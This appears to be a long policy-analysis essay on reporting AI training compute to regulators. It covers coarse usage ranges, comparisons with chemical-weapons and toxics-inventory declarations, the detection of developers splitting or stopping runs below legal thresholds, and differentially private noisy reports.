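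Hysteresis keeps customers whose use hovers around an edge from switching ranges repeatedly. The provider changes a customer's range only after its use has passed the edge by some margin. With a 20% margin at the 3.16-unit edge, a customer would move up above 3.8 units and down below 2.6, so one alternating between 3 and 3.3 would stay where it was. However, when the range does change, a rival who knows the margin can apply the same calculation to the shifted edge. The rule also can't apply to a legal threshold without hiding real crossings. With a 20% margin at the 10-unit edge, A would stay in the lower range at 12 units, because it would move up only above 12.

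Reporting less often also helps. If C's provider reported one quarter's use each year instead of every quarter, C's use would roughly double between reports, and the first change of range would show only that its initial use was between 4.8 and 10 units. However, the regulator could then learn of a crossing up to a year late. All these measures reduce the number of revealing changes, but they give no guarantee against someone who already knows enough. Randomised rounding, which sometimes puts a customer in a neighbouring range by chance, can provide such a guarantee.

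### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses ranges for a similar problem. Its Schedule 3 lists chemicals that can be used in weapons but also have large industrial uses. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires countries to declare every plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year. The declaration gives the site's name, owner and address and the purpose of production, but reports the amount only as one of five ranges: 30–200, 200–1,000, 1,000–10,000, 10,000–100,000 or over 100,000 tonnes.

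These ranges are also spaced by ratio, with each edge between 5 and 10 times the one before. The declarations go to the treaty's Technical Secretariat, which carries out inspections, so the ranges hide a plant's exact output even from the inspecting body. Other member countries, including those of the plant's foreign competitors, can ask for the list of sites and the chemicals made there, but that rule does not entitle them to the production ranges.

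Sites that produce more than 200 tonnes are liable to inspection, so the lowest edge between ranges is also a legal threshold. The treaty has no equivalent of the extra edge at 8 units, so a site that made 195 tonnes falls in the same range as one that made 31, and the Secretariat cannot use the ranges to single out sites just below the threshold.

The Secretariat chooses sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each one. No site receives more than two of these routine inspections a year. Each country also has an annual limit for Schedule 3 sites and another class of chemical plants combined. The limit is three inspections plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a total of 20, so a country with 100 sites receives at most eight. Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. They check that activities match the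 declaration and, in particular, that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty's most tightly controlled group. They see the site's records only if they and the host country agree that this would help, so they may leave without establishing the exact tonnage.

The treaty also requires each country to declare its total production of each chemical as a quantity, which can reveal a site's output more precisely than its range does. Suppose two sites make all of a country's supply, one in the lowest range and the other in the next, and the national total is 1,150 tonnes. The smaller site made at most 200 tonnes, so the larger one made between 950 and 1,000. If there is only one site, the total is its output. A compute regulator that collected ranges for customers and an exact total from their provider would face the same problem.

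### The toxics inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory uses ranges for a different reason. Factories and other facilities report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the data. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Reporting; Community Right-to-know* (1988), which created the reporting form, allowed ranges for releases under 1,000 pounds because the agency expected small businesses to benefit most. The agency meant to allow ranges only for the 1987 to 1989 reporting years, but the 2026 instructions still allow them.

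A facility may now choose a code for 1 to 10, 11 to 499 or 500 to 999 pounds instead of estimating the amount. For 1,000 pounds or more, it must give an estimate. Facilities cannot use the codes for releases of chemicals of special concern, even small ones. The inventory thus reports small amounts coarsely and large amounts precisely, the reverse of what a large compute customer would want. Facilities can claim the identity of a chemical as a trade secret. The nearest equivalent to a customer's compute is the quantity of a chemical that a facility manufactures, processes or uses, which EPA does not ask for on the main form.

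The form asks for the largest amount of a chemical on site at any time during the year. Every facility reports this amount as a range, even for chemicals of special concern. For most chemicals, the form has eleven range codes, from under 100 pounds to over a billion. The lower ranges go up by factors of ten.

Facilities send the forms to the EPA and to their state or tribe, and the public can look up the results. Some public data tools replace a release range with its midpoint, so a release of 12 pounds appears as 250. Using midpoints for B and C would show both at 6.6 units, even though B used 9.5. Publishing both ends of the range would avoid this false precision.

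These ranges are backed by better records than the chemical-weapons ones. Facilities must keep their reports for at least three years, along with the calculations and documents they used, and EPA may request them when it reviews data quality. The records are not always exact, because the law requires only reasonable estimates and no new monitoring just for the inventory, but a regulator can trace a code back to its evidence. For compute, a provider's billing records could serve the same purpose, but no comparable check exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on self-reported compute, without an independent technical means of verifying it.

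### Tiers in proposed AI agreements

Several proposals for international AI agreements already divide training runs into a few ranges, though to assign duties rather than to protect trade secrets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Four set limits on total training compute, and three of those have a regulated tier below a prohibited one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, requires monitoring in the regulated tier. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and the proposal by Miotti and colleagues require a licence. The fourth proposal, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, has only a prohibition.

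| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above (FLOP) | Prohibition above (FLOP) | Where the six customers would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 | A to D prohibited, E and F below |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | All prohibited |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | A to D licensed, E and F below |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | A to D licensed, E and F below |

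Two thresholds create three tiers, so reporting only a run's tier would convey at most 1.6 bits of information. Two developers could both report a middle tier even if one used up to 100 times as much compute as the other. Each middle tier is therefore wider than any range with an upper limit in the chemical-weapons scheme.

The reports that Scher and colleagues propose would reveal far more than a coarse range. Countries would report a run in the middle tier before it starts, with an estimate of its total FLOP and access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run at the training site. Only developers below 10^22 FLOP would keep their figures private, and a run of that size takes 16 H100 chips about a week.

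Some of the proposals also limit processing speed, so a reader can combine two sets of ranges. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit anything faster than 10^19 FLOP per second. A and B averaged about 1.5 × 10^19 and 1.2 × 10^19 over their 90 days, so both would break that limit despite using far less than 10^27 FLOP in total. A run within the speed limit would need more than three years to reach the limit on total compute.

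Fixed edges are harder to keep if tiers move, as they may have to when algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the agreement's technical body change the thresholds immediately when waiting posed a security risk, but the executive council would need to approve the change after thirty days. If the regulator lowered a threshold from 10 units to 8 while B's use stayed at 9.5, the reports before and after the change would together show that B's use was between 8 and 10, just as the extra edge did.

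A regulator that already collects ranges can avoid this by moving the threshold to the edge of an existing range. Lowering it from 10 units to 3.16 would extend the duty to B and C without any new information about their compute, because the regulator already knew that both were between those two values. But the threshold can then move only in large steps. If algorithms keep improving at the rate cited earlier, it would have to drop by one range about every 15 months to keep up.

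## Detecting runs kept just below a threshold

A regulator that finds B in the range from 3.16 to 10 units doesn't know why B's run stopped short of the threshold. B may have had an efficient method and needed no more compute. It may have wanted a larger model and ended the run early to avoid the duties that begin at 10 units. Or the run may be part of a larger run, with the rest at another provider or under another account.

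Only in the last explanation has a developer crossed the threshold and hidden it. Banking law uses the term "structuring" for arranging activity so that each reported part stays under a threshold that the whole exceeds. A developer that deliberately trains a smaller model to stay under the threshold has obeyed the rule, and if larger models are more dangerous, the rule has worked. The regulator would still want to know, because many developers stopping just short would suggest that the duties are expensive, or that the threshold is set where it changes little about the models people build.

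To recognise an efficient run, the regulator needs to know the model's compute, its test results and the size the developer originally planned. Low compute alone is not evidence of avoidance, as Anthropic's leading models under 10^26 FLOP show. The developer's plans would also contain evidence that it sized a run to the threshold, for example if it cut the training budget after learning of the rule. To recognise part of a larger run, the regulator needs other providers' records and some sign that the workloads belong together, such as one starting from the partly trained model that another produced. Neither a coarse range nor an exact compute figure includes this additional information.

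### Deposits just under 10,000 dollars

The best-known reporting threshold of this kind is for cash. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, banks and casinos file a currency transaction report when someone's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in one day. The report gives the person's name, address and taxpayer number, and goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau.

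FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* describes a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days to avoid a currency report. The bank does not have to add up deposits from different days for that report. But if it suspects the customer is evading the rule, and the amounts meet the minimum for a suspicious activity report, it should file one. The cash rules therefore combine a fixed threshold with a second report that depends on judgement. A compute rule that requires reports only when compute use crosses a threshold lacks this second report.

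The offence also covers customers who use several banks. Under the federal regulation quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*, the transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any single institution on any single day. Someone who splits $12,000 between two banks to avoid a report has structured the money, although neither bank has to file a currency report. *Unlawful Structuring of Currency Transactions*, a Florida defence lawyer's guide, explains that prosecutors must prove that the customer kept the deposits under $10,000 specifically to evade the report, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 because that was the day's takings has not committed the offence.

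Accounts differ on how easy structuring is to find. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a paper for a conference at the Central Bank of The Bahamas, says banks are adept at it because their software tracks the size and frequency of deposits across branches. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice*, cites older legal research that found structuring difficult to detect. Both may be right, because a bank sees the exact amount of every deposit at its own branches but none of those at other banks. A compute provider is in much the same position. Someone with only the currency reports would see no deposits below the threshold, just as a regulator that receives only threshold-crossing reports would see no runs below it.

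### How to measure a cluster

Researchers look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many cases lie just below a threshold. The technique, called bunching estimation, compares the observed count there with the count that a smooth curve would predict:

excess = sum of (observed count − expected count) over the intervals just below the threshold

The expected count is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what people would have done without the rule. The researcher divides the scale into narrow intervals, counts the cases in each, and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the intervals where avoidance would show up. The researcher then uses the curve to estimate the expected counts for the omitted intervals.

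Banks seldom share transaction data, so Nershi applied the method to cryptocurrency exchanges, which publish their trades. Under international standards, exchanges were supposed to check customers' identities for transactions of 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries adopted that threshold, while others required checks on everyone or had no rule yet. Nershi collected trades from 1 July to 3 September 2020, with 22 exchanges in the final sample. Nershi grouped trades between 750 and 1,250 dollars or euros into intervals of 10, and left out the 100 units just below the threshold when fitting the curve.

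At Binance US, which had to screen every customer, the estimate was 0.04, effectively zero. At Coinmetro in Estonia, which had to screen only transactions over the threshold, it was 58.8. Nershi interprets this as nearly 59 times more transactions than predicted, but that seems too high, because the formula divides the total excess across ten intervals by the average expected count in one. The ten intervals together held about 69 intervals' worth of trades, roughly seven times as many as expected. For most groups of threshold-screening exchanges, the estimates ranged from about two to eight, or 20% to 80% more trades than expected by the same arithmetic.

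Round numbers might attract trades anyway, so Nershi repeated the test at 500 and 1,500, where no rule applied, and mostly found no cluster. Exchanges that screened everybody or nobody also had no cluster below 1,000. When the British Virgin Islands introduced a threshold during the study, the share of trades $10 and $50 below it rose at exchanges there relative to unregulated exchanges. Together these comparisons make avoidance the most likely explanation for the clusters, but they do not identify who was avoiding the checks. Nershi acknowledges that the method cannot link any single transaction to crime.

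### French firms with 49 employees

A cluster can also appear in the reports when there is none in the actual activity. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and report more about its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, revised in 2016, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. They used a power law as their smooth curve, under which the number of firms falls by the same proportion each time their size doubles. The actual figures had a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above, then followed a power law again at a lower level.

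Garicano and colleagues used the bulge, the valley and the lower level to estimate how much the rules cost. They found that the burden on a firm above the threshold was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. In principle, a regulator could similarly use the number of AI developers that stop just below a threshold to estimate how much they would pay to avoid the duties that apply above it.

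Earlier studies measured firm size mainly by the number of employees that firms declared in their tax returns. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) instead used social-security records, which list employees individually, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Many firms had apparently grown past 50 and declared a lower number. They had little reason to declare the true number, since in practice nobody penalised a false figure, and enforcement of the works-council rule depended on the size in the tax return. If firms did under-report in this way, the rules probably cost them less than the earlier estimate. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a policy brief on the same research, calls for more direct monitoring of compliance.

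A cluster just below a threshold in developers' own compute estimates would therefore not prove that they had trained smaller models. The EU guidelines reportedly tolerate errors of up to 30%, so the estimates could cluster there even if the true amounts did not. Providers' billing records could serve the same purpose as the social-security files. If the cluster also appeared in those records, developers were probably limiting their runs. If not, the regulator should check how they had calculated their estimates.

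### Wide ranges and few runs

Nershi's intervals were 1% as wide as the threshold. At a threshold of 10 units, that would mean intervals of 0.1 unit, which would reveal the near-exact figures that coarse ranges are supposed to replace. If a range instead runs from 3.16 to 10 units, the regulator gets a single count that combines the cluster just below the threshold with all the other runs in that range.

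Suppose 3,000 training runs a year were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 and 100 units. About 145 would fall between 8 and 10 units. If 200 developers who would have exceeded the 10-unit threshold stopped in that interval instead, the count would rise to about 345. Chance alone typically changes the count by about 12 in either direction, so a regulator with exact figures would almost certainly notice the cluster.

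With coarse ranges, the regulator would see the count between 3.16 and 10 units rise from 750 to 950. That is still more than chance would explain, but the extra runs could be anywhere in the range. The count would also be 950 if 200 developers had found that 4 units were enough for a good model. The regulator could not easily use the smooth curve to rule this out, because only three other ranges lie between 1 and 100 units, and one of those has lost the runs that moved.

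There aren't 3,000 such AI runs a year. With 30 runs spread in the same way, the expected number between 8 and 10 units is about 1.5. Even without avoidance, four or more would fall in that range a little over 5% of the time, so a regulator that wanted a false-alarm rate below 5% would have to see at least five before flagging avoidance. The next table shows how often this test would detect avoidance, assuming exact figures.

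| Developers that stopped between 8 and 10 units to avoid the threshold | Chance that the test detects a cluster |
|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 18% |
| 3 of 30 | 43% |
| 4 of 30 | 77% |
| 5 of 30 | 100% |

If 2 runs in 30 were kept just below the threshold, the test would miss them 82% of the time, even though the proportion is the same as 200 in 3,000. With coarse ranges, it would miss them even more often, because they would raise the expected count between 3.16 and 10 units only from 7.5 to 9.5, and that count normally varies by two or three runs.

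Accounting errors spread out the cluster further. With the 15% standard deviation assumed earlier, more than a third of runs at exactly 9.5 units would appear above the threshold. Pooling several years would provide more runs, but frontier compute has doubled about every six months, so the smooth curve would change from year to year.

When there are few runs, the regulator can examine each one individually. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) counted fewer than a dozen organisations then able to train at the scale of 10^26 FLOP. With so few developers, a regulator could ask each one for its plans. But it has to know which developers to ask, and coarse reports can hide this when a customer uses several providers.

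### Six units at each of two providers

Suppose a seventh customer, G, uses 6 units at one provider and 6 at another. Each provider reports G between 3.16 and 10 units. If the regulator can tell that both reports concern the same customer, it can add the two lower edges and the two upper ones:

3.16 + 3.16 < G's total ≤ 10 + 10

The total is between 6.3 and 20 units, so the regulator cannot tell whether it is above 10. If G's use at each provider is equally likely to be anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, and the two amounts are independent, the total exceeds 10 about 72% of the time. That might justify asking G about its use, but a regulator that treated it as proof would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

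| What each provider reports about G | What G's total could be (units) |
|---|---|
| No crossing of the threshold | 0 to 20 |
| A range, 3.16 to 10 | 6.3 to 20 |
| A range, 5 to 10, after adding an edge at 5 | More than 10, up to 20 |
| The exact figure, 6 | 12 |

An extra edge at half the threshold would settle this case, because two amounts above 5 units must add up to more than 10. But it would also let anyone who reads the report work out C's amount, 6 units, to within a factor of two. Some cases would also remain unsettled. If a customer had 4 units at one provider and 8 at the other, a reader could tell only that the total was between 8.2 and 15, which could be on either side of the threshold.

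Even the exact total would not prove that G had structured a run, because it is only an upper limit on the size of any single run. If G trained two separate models of 6 units each, neither crossed a threshold that applies to each model, as California's does. If G trained one model of 12 units with two providers, it crossed the threshold, but it may have used both because neither had enough chips. The regulator needs to know whether the two workloads trained the same model and, if so, why G divided the training.

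### Watching use below the threshold

Heim and Egan recommend that the government monitor compute below the threshold as well as above it. US providers would report every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world. A sudden increase in small-scale use from one country might indicate structuring, or equally that developers there were sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. The totals would hardly help with G, because its 12 units could come from any number of customers in the region.

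Heim and Egan suggest that providers keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10 units, A, B and C would trigger the 50% warning, and A and B would also trigger the 80% warning. G would trigger the 50% warning at both providers but not the 80% warning at either.

Heim and Egan also want providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold, using a technique such as private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. If each provider listed the customers above 50%, the comparison would reveal G and keep the rest confidential. This would protect customers better than a common database. Heim and Egan add that providers could send their data only to the government if sharing it with each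 other raised antitrust concerns.

The warning level determines what the comparison can find. If a customer splits more than the threshold of 10 units between two providers, at least one must supply more than 5, so a 50% warning always alerts at least one provider. That provider then has to check whether the customer also appears in the other's records, including those below 50%. With more providers, the level that guarantees an alert is the threshold divided by the number of providers. For nine providers it would be about 1.1 units, which is below D's use and far below what a regulator would otherwise consider close to the threshold.

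Heim and colleagues expect a large run to be hard to divide in practice. They argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold lies just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part of the next model below it. Few providers have that much capacity. This argument applies to a frontier run of 100 units, but a developer could keep a run of 12 units below the threshold by splitting it between two providers.

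### Linking workloads step by step

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for finding structured runs. The method would use technical records of each workload (a job that a customer runs on rented chips) and would not use coarse usage reports.

The provider first classifies each workload, using limits on total compute, compute per second and the speed of the connections between groups of chips. If the customer declares the workload to be training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, a workload above all three limits counts as training, one above only some of them as potentially training, and one below all of them as not training. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job does not defeat this test, because a customer can add activity to a training run but cannot remove the computation it needs.

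The limit for total compute has to be far below the legal threshold because each part of a divided run may be small. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest classifying workloads from 10^24 FLOP, or 0.1 units. Renting chips for that much compute would cost about $2.6 million on the earlier assumptions. All six customers in the original example exceed this lower limit, including F at 0.4 units. A threshold-crossing report would never include F, but this scheme needs records of F's hardware, running times and network traffic.

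The next step is to link the workloads by customer. Providers verify their customers' identities and share information on the larger workloads with one another or with a central body. They all use the same identifier for a given customer, which can be a code instead of a name.

The last step adds up the compute of workloads that could belong together. It combines workloads that ran one after another, but combines those that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, as parts of one training run normally would. A further check combines sequential and simultaneous workloads. The scheme marks the customer for inspection if the total compute exceeds the legal threshold or if the combined compute per second is too high.

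For G, the outcome would depend on timing. Both workloads are well above 0.1 unit, so they count at least as potentially training. If they ran in succession, the total is 12 units and G gets an inspection. This happens even if G trained two unrelated models, because the scheme doesn't check whether the second workload continued the first. If they ran in parallel, the scheme adds them only if they exchanged enough data.

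The limit on compute per second would catch many more customers. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. For a 10^26 FLOP model and three years, the limit is about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 2,600 H100 chips at the effective rate used earlier. D used 1.5 units in 90 days, an average of 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which is over the limit. If the scheme also applies this limit to single workloads, it would send A, B, C and D for inspection, a false-alarm rate of 60% among the five customers that never crossed the threshold. If a frontier model were instead taken to require 10^27 FLOP, the limit would be ten times higher and would catch only A and B.

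Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs, and they think the added burden is small because few companies can afford frontier training. That may hold for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the scheme starts at 10^24 FLOP. In a 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues, including Fist, warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high. The two papers differ partly because an inspection is milder than reporting a customer to a regulator, but an inspected customer may have to reveal much more than a usage figure.

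The scheme assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers verify their customers, can record the necessary measurements, and agree to share data. Seferis and Fist regard data sharing as mainly a political problem because it requires cooperation between jurisdictions such as the US, the EU and China. The scheme also assumes that developers want to finish training within about 18 months. A developer willing to take three years or more could escape detection, but Seferis and Fist consider that safe enough because the state of the art would have moved on.

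The scheme has no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate, because Seferis and Fist support it by reasoning through the cases and do not test it on workload records. They acknowledge that the available datasets do not represent frontier training. Heim and colleagues describe the closest evidence, classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy in a collection of over 3,000 workloads. But in such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether providers' data can reliably show that a training workload exceeds a compute threshold.

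The proposal is weakest against training divided between sites that communicate very little. Seferis and Fist consider this the one case their method could miss, though experiments had so far covered only models much smaller than those at the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment, concluding that newer training methods make parallel structuring much more feasible and that it will be hard to detect unless providers share information.

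None of this research documents a case of structuring in AI training, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* leaves open how likely anyone is to attempt it. Developers have had limited reason to try, because the US has revoked its federal reporting rule and SB 53 does not make compute reporting one of its main duties. The incentive is stronger in the EU, where crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers testing and security duties, and it would grow elsewhere if new laws attached similar duties to a threshold.

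Seferis and Fist also want regulators to revisit the scheme regularly as algorithms improve. Each time a regulator lowered the legal threshold to keep up, it would have to lower the level of use at which record-keeping starts too, so the records would cover more small customers.

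## Adding calibrated noise to usage reports

A provider that reports in coarse ranges always gives the same range for the same amount of use. If one range ends at 10 units, a rival that has narrowed customer B's use to either 9.9 or 10.1 can tell from the report which it was. The provider can prevent this by adding a random positive or negative number to B's use and reporting the sum. A report of 10.3 could then have come from either amount, so the rival can only revise how likely it thinks each one is.

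Calibrated noise is random noise sized to limit how much a report can change any reader's odds about the true figure. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined that limit, now known as differential privacy, in their 2006 paper *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

### The definition and the Laplace mechanism

Let M be a random procedure that turns data into a report. It satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible reports,

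Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

Neighbouring datasets differ only in the piece of data that needs protection. The constant e is about 2.718. The inequality must hold in both directions, so no report can be much more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour.

Suppose a rival thinks two neighbouring possibilities are equally likely. At an epsilon of 1, a report can move the odds to at most 2.72 to 1, making the rival 73% sure of one of them. The limit is 52.5% at an epsilon of 0.1 and 99.3% at an epsilon of 5. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many systems have used values up to 20, which do not always protect much. Near, Darais and colleagues completed the final version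 of the guidelines in 2025.

To choose the noise, the provider needs the sensitivity of the figure it reports. This is the most that the true figure can change between neighbouring datasets. The standard method, the Laplace mechanism, draws the noise z from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero:

density of z = (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), with b = sensitivity ÷ ε

The number b is the scale of the noise. Half of all draws fall within 0.69b of zero, and 95% fall within 3b. The variance is 2b² (Ünsal and Önen, 2022, *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy*), so the standard deviation is about 1.41b.

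A short calculation shows why this meets the definition. If the true use is x, the density of a report y is proportional to e^(−|y−x|/b). Dividing this by the density for a neighbouring use x′ gives

e^((|y−x′| − |y−x|)/b) ≤ e^(|x−x′|/b) ≤ e^(sensitivity/b) = e^ε

The first step holds because the distance from y to x′ is at most the distance from y to x plus the distance from x to x′. The calculation does not depend on what the rival already knew. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) uses this independence to distinguish differential privacy from methods whose protection fails when an attacker combines several releases.

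If the provider adds noise of scale 1, the report can change the rival's odds between 9.9 and 10.1 units by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. A rival that starts out 50% sure of either figure can become at most 55% sure, whereas the coarse range would have made it certain.

### Choosing what to hide

The definition of differential privacy does not specify how neighbouring datasets differ, so the report's designer has to decide. This choice is called the privacy unit, and Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important to real privacy than epsilon. For a single customer's figure, the privacy unit is the difference in use that the noise should hide.

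| What the noise hides at epsilon 1 | Noise scale (units of 10^25 FLOP) | Half of reports are off by more than | One report in 20 is off by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of 0.1 unit | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| A change of 1 unit | 1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| A customer's whole use, capped at 20 units | 20 | 14 | 60 |
| A customer's whole use, capped at 100 units | 100 | 69 | 300 |

If the noise is calibrated to protect a change of 1 unit, B's report falls between 8.8 and 10.2 half the time. B has a guarantee that a reader who starts from even odds cannot use the report to tell 9.5 units from 8.5 or 10.5 with more than 73% confidence. That would hide a few extra experiments or a run slightly longer than planned, but not that B is a large customer. B and F differ by 9.1 units, so a report could shift the odds between them by a factor of up to e^9.1, or about 9,000, and a reader could become almost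 certain which of the two had filed it.

Hiding B's whole use gives a much stronger guarantee. With noise of scale 20, even a customer that used nothing and one that used 20 units are hard to tell apart. By the first yardstick, no single report can convey more than 1.44 bits about B's use, however surprising it is. An exact yes-or-no report has no such limit, and in F's case an unexpected yes conveyed 6.6 bits. But the noisy figure is nearly useless on its own, since about 61% of B's reports would be below zero or above 20. The provider can replace these with 0 or 20 without weakening the guarantee, because processing a noisy figure afterwards reveals nothing more about the original.

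The cap is necessary because use has no natural upper limit, and without a cap no amount of noise would hide every possible difference. But with a cap of 20 units, the provider treats a frontier run of 100 units as 20 before adding noise, so the regulator cannot distinguish it from a run a fifth of its size. Raising the cap to 100 solves that problem but makes the noise five times larger for everyone, including F.

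If the provider adds the noise, both promises hold against anyone who reads the report, including the regulator, anyone who steals the regulator's files and any rival that obtains them. They do not hold against the provider, which knows the exact figure. They also do not hide that B is a customer if the provider files a report under B's name. To hide that too, the provider would have to file equally noisy reports for companies that bought nothing from it, or combine its customers into a noisy total.

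Privacy units can also cover too short a time. Near and Darais give the example of a household electricity meter, where noise that hides a single reading does not hide a trend over many readings, such as the constant draw of Bitcoin-mining equipment. Similarly, noise that hides one day of a customer's compute leaves a 90-day training run visible.

The definition of a customer matters for a similar reason. If the noise is set to protect each account and a developer has three, epsilon for the developer as a whole can be three times as large as for one account. To protect a corporate group properly, a provider would have to treat it as one customer, which requires knowing which accounts belong to it. A regulator looking for structured runs needs the same information.

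Adding noise to a usage report does not hide exact information released in some other way. If B's provider files an exact threshold-crossing report alongside the noisy figure, every reader knows which side of 10 units B is on. The same is true if crossing the threshold obliges a company to do something visible, such as publish a safety plan. Differential privacy can still protect the remaining detail, but it cannot hide whether a company used 9.9 or 10.1 units if the law publicly treats the two differently.

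### Who adds the noise

In the local model of differential privacy, each reporter adds noise to its figure before sending it. In the central model, one party collects the exact figures, totals them and adds noise once. Dwork and colleagues used the central model in 2006, so everyone had to trust their hypothetical server with the data.

Adding noise once, to the total, gives a much more accurate total than adding it to each customer's figure. If the privacy unit is a change of 1 unit in one customer's use, the total also changes by at most 1, so noise of scale 1 is enough. Its standard deviation is 1.4 units on a total of 30. If the same noise is added to each of the six figures instead, the errors partly cancel when the regulator sums them, but the standard deviation of the total is still 3.5 units. The ratio between the two standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of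 customers, reaching about 24 with 600 customers.

The central model requires someone to hold the exact figures, and a regulator that holds them is an attractive target for spies, as Sastry and colleagues worried. A provider could fill this role for its own customers, since it already has their figures. But a total across customers does not identify which of them crossed a threshold. A regulator that needs a report on each customer has to either accept noise in each figure or see the exact figures.

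Unlike both models, rounding involves no randomness. The reported range always contains the true figure, and if one range ends at the threshold, the report correctly shows which side of it the customer is on. A noisy report can put the customer on the wrong side. Unless the provider can prove that it drew the noise fairly, the regulator also cannot tell whether a wrong figure is due to chance or misreporting.

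Rounding, however, does not limit what a well-informed reader can learn. *Privacy in Statistics and Machine Learning Lecture 4*, from a course on differential privacy, uses a related method, k-anonymity, as an example of a method that lacks a general guarantee. K-anonymity replaces some exact entries in a table with sets of possible values, much as a coarse range does. Two ranges with different edges can together reveal more than either authority intended, as they did for B. Two noisy reports at epsilon 1 also reveal more than one, but their combined privacy loss is at most epsilon 2.

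The provider can combine the methods by adding noise and then reporting the range the noisy figure falls in, which is a form of randomised rounding. With noise of scale 1, the report would place B in the range above 10 units about 30% of the time. The range is no less private than the noisy figure, and it avoids decimals that suggest false precision. But it is less informative, because the reader cannot tell whether the noisy figure was 10.1 or 13.

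### Protection that weakens with distance

The choice between hiding 1 unit and hiding everything is less stark than the table suggests. Noise of scale 1 gives some protection to larger differences too, and the amount falls steadily as the difference grows. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues generalised differential privacy to cover this case, replacing the fixed limit with one that depends on the distance between two possible values:

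Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × |x − x′|) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

This is metric differential privacy, which *Linear and Range Counting under Metric-based Local Differential Privacy* (2019) applies to counts in the local model. It needs no cap, because the limit on how well a reader can tell two values apart depends only on the distance between them. At epsilon 1 per unit, a reader who starts from even odds can become at most 55% sure whether a report came from E or F, which differ by 0.2 units. The limit is 92% for A and B, which are 2.5 units apart, and 97% for B and C, which are 3.5 units apart.

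Such a guarantee suits a customer that wants to hide the exact size of a run but does not mind people knowing it is large. It also suits the regulator, because the reported figure stays useful. But a fixed distance affects small and large customers very differently. One unit is two and a half times F's entire use but only 1% of a 100-unit frontier run.

Measuring distance by ratio corrects this, as spacing the edges by ratio did for coarse ranges. The provider multiplies the customer's use by a random factor:

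report = x × e^z, where z is Laplace noise of scale ln(k) ÷ ε

At epsilon 1, this makes any two amounts within a factor k of each other hard to distinguish.

| Factor hidden at epsilon 1 | Half of reports are within a factor of | 95% of reports are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 |

If the noise hides differences of 10%, then 95% of B's reports fall between 7.1 and 12.6 units, and 95% of F's fall between 0.3 and 0.53. The EU guidelines reportedly accept about as much error in compute estimates. But an accounting error does not protect a customer in the same way, because a rival may know the customer's true utilization and the provider is likely to repeat the same error every quarter, whereas nobody can predict the noise.

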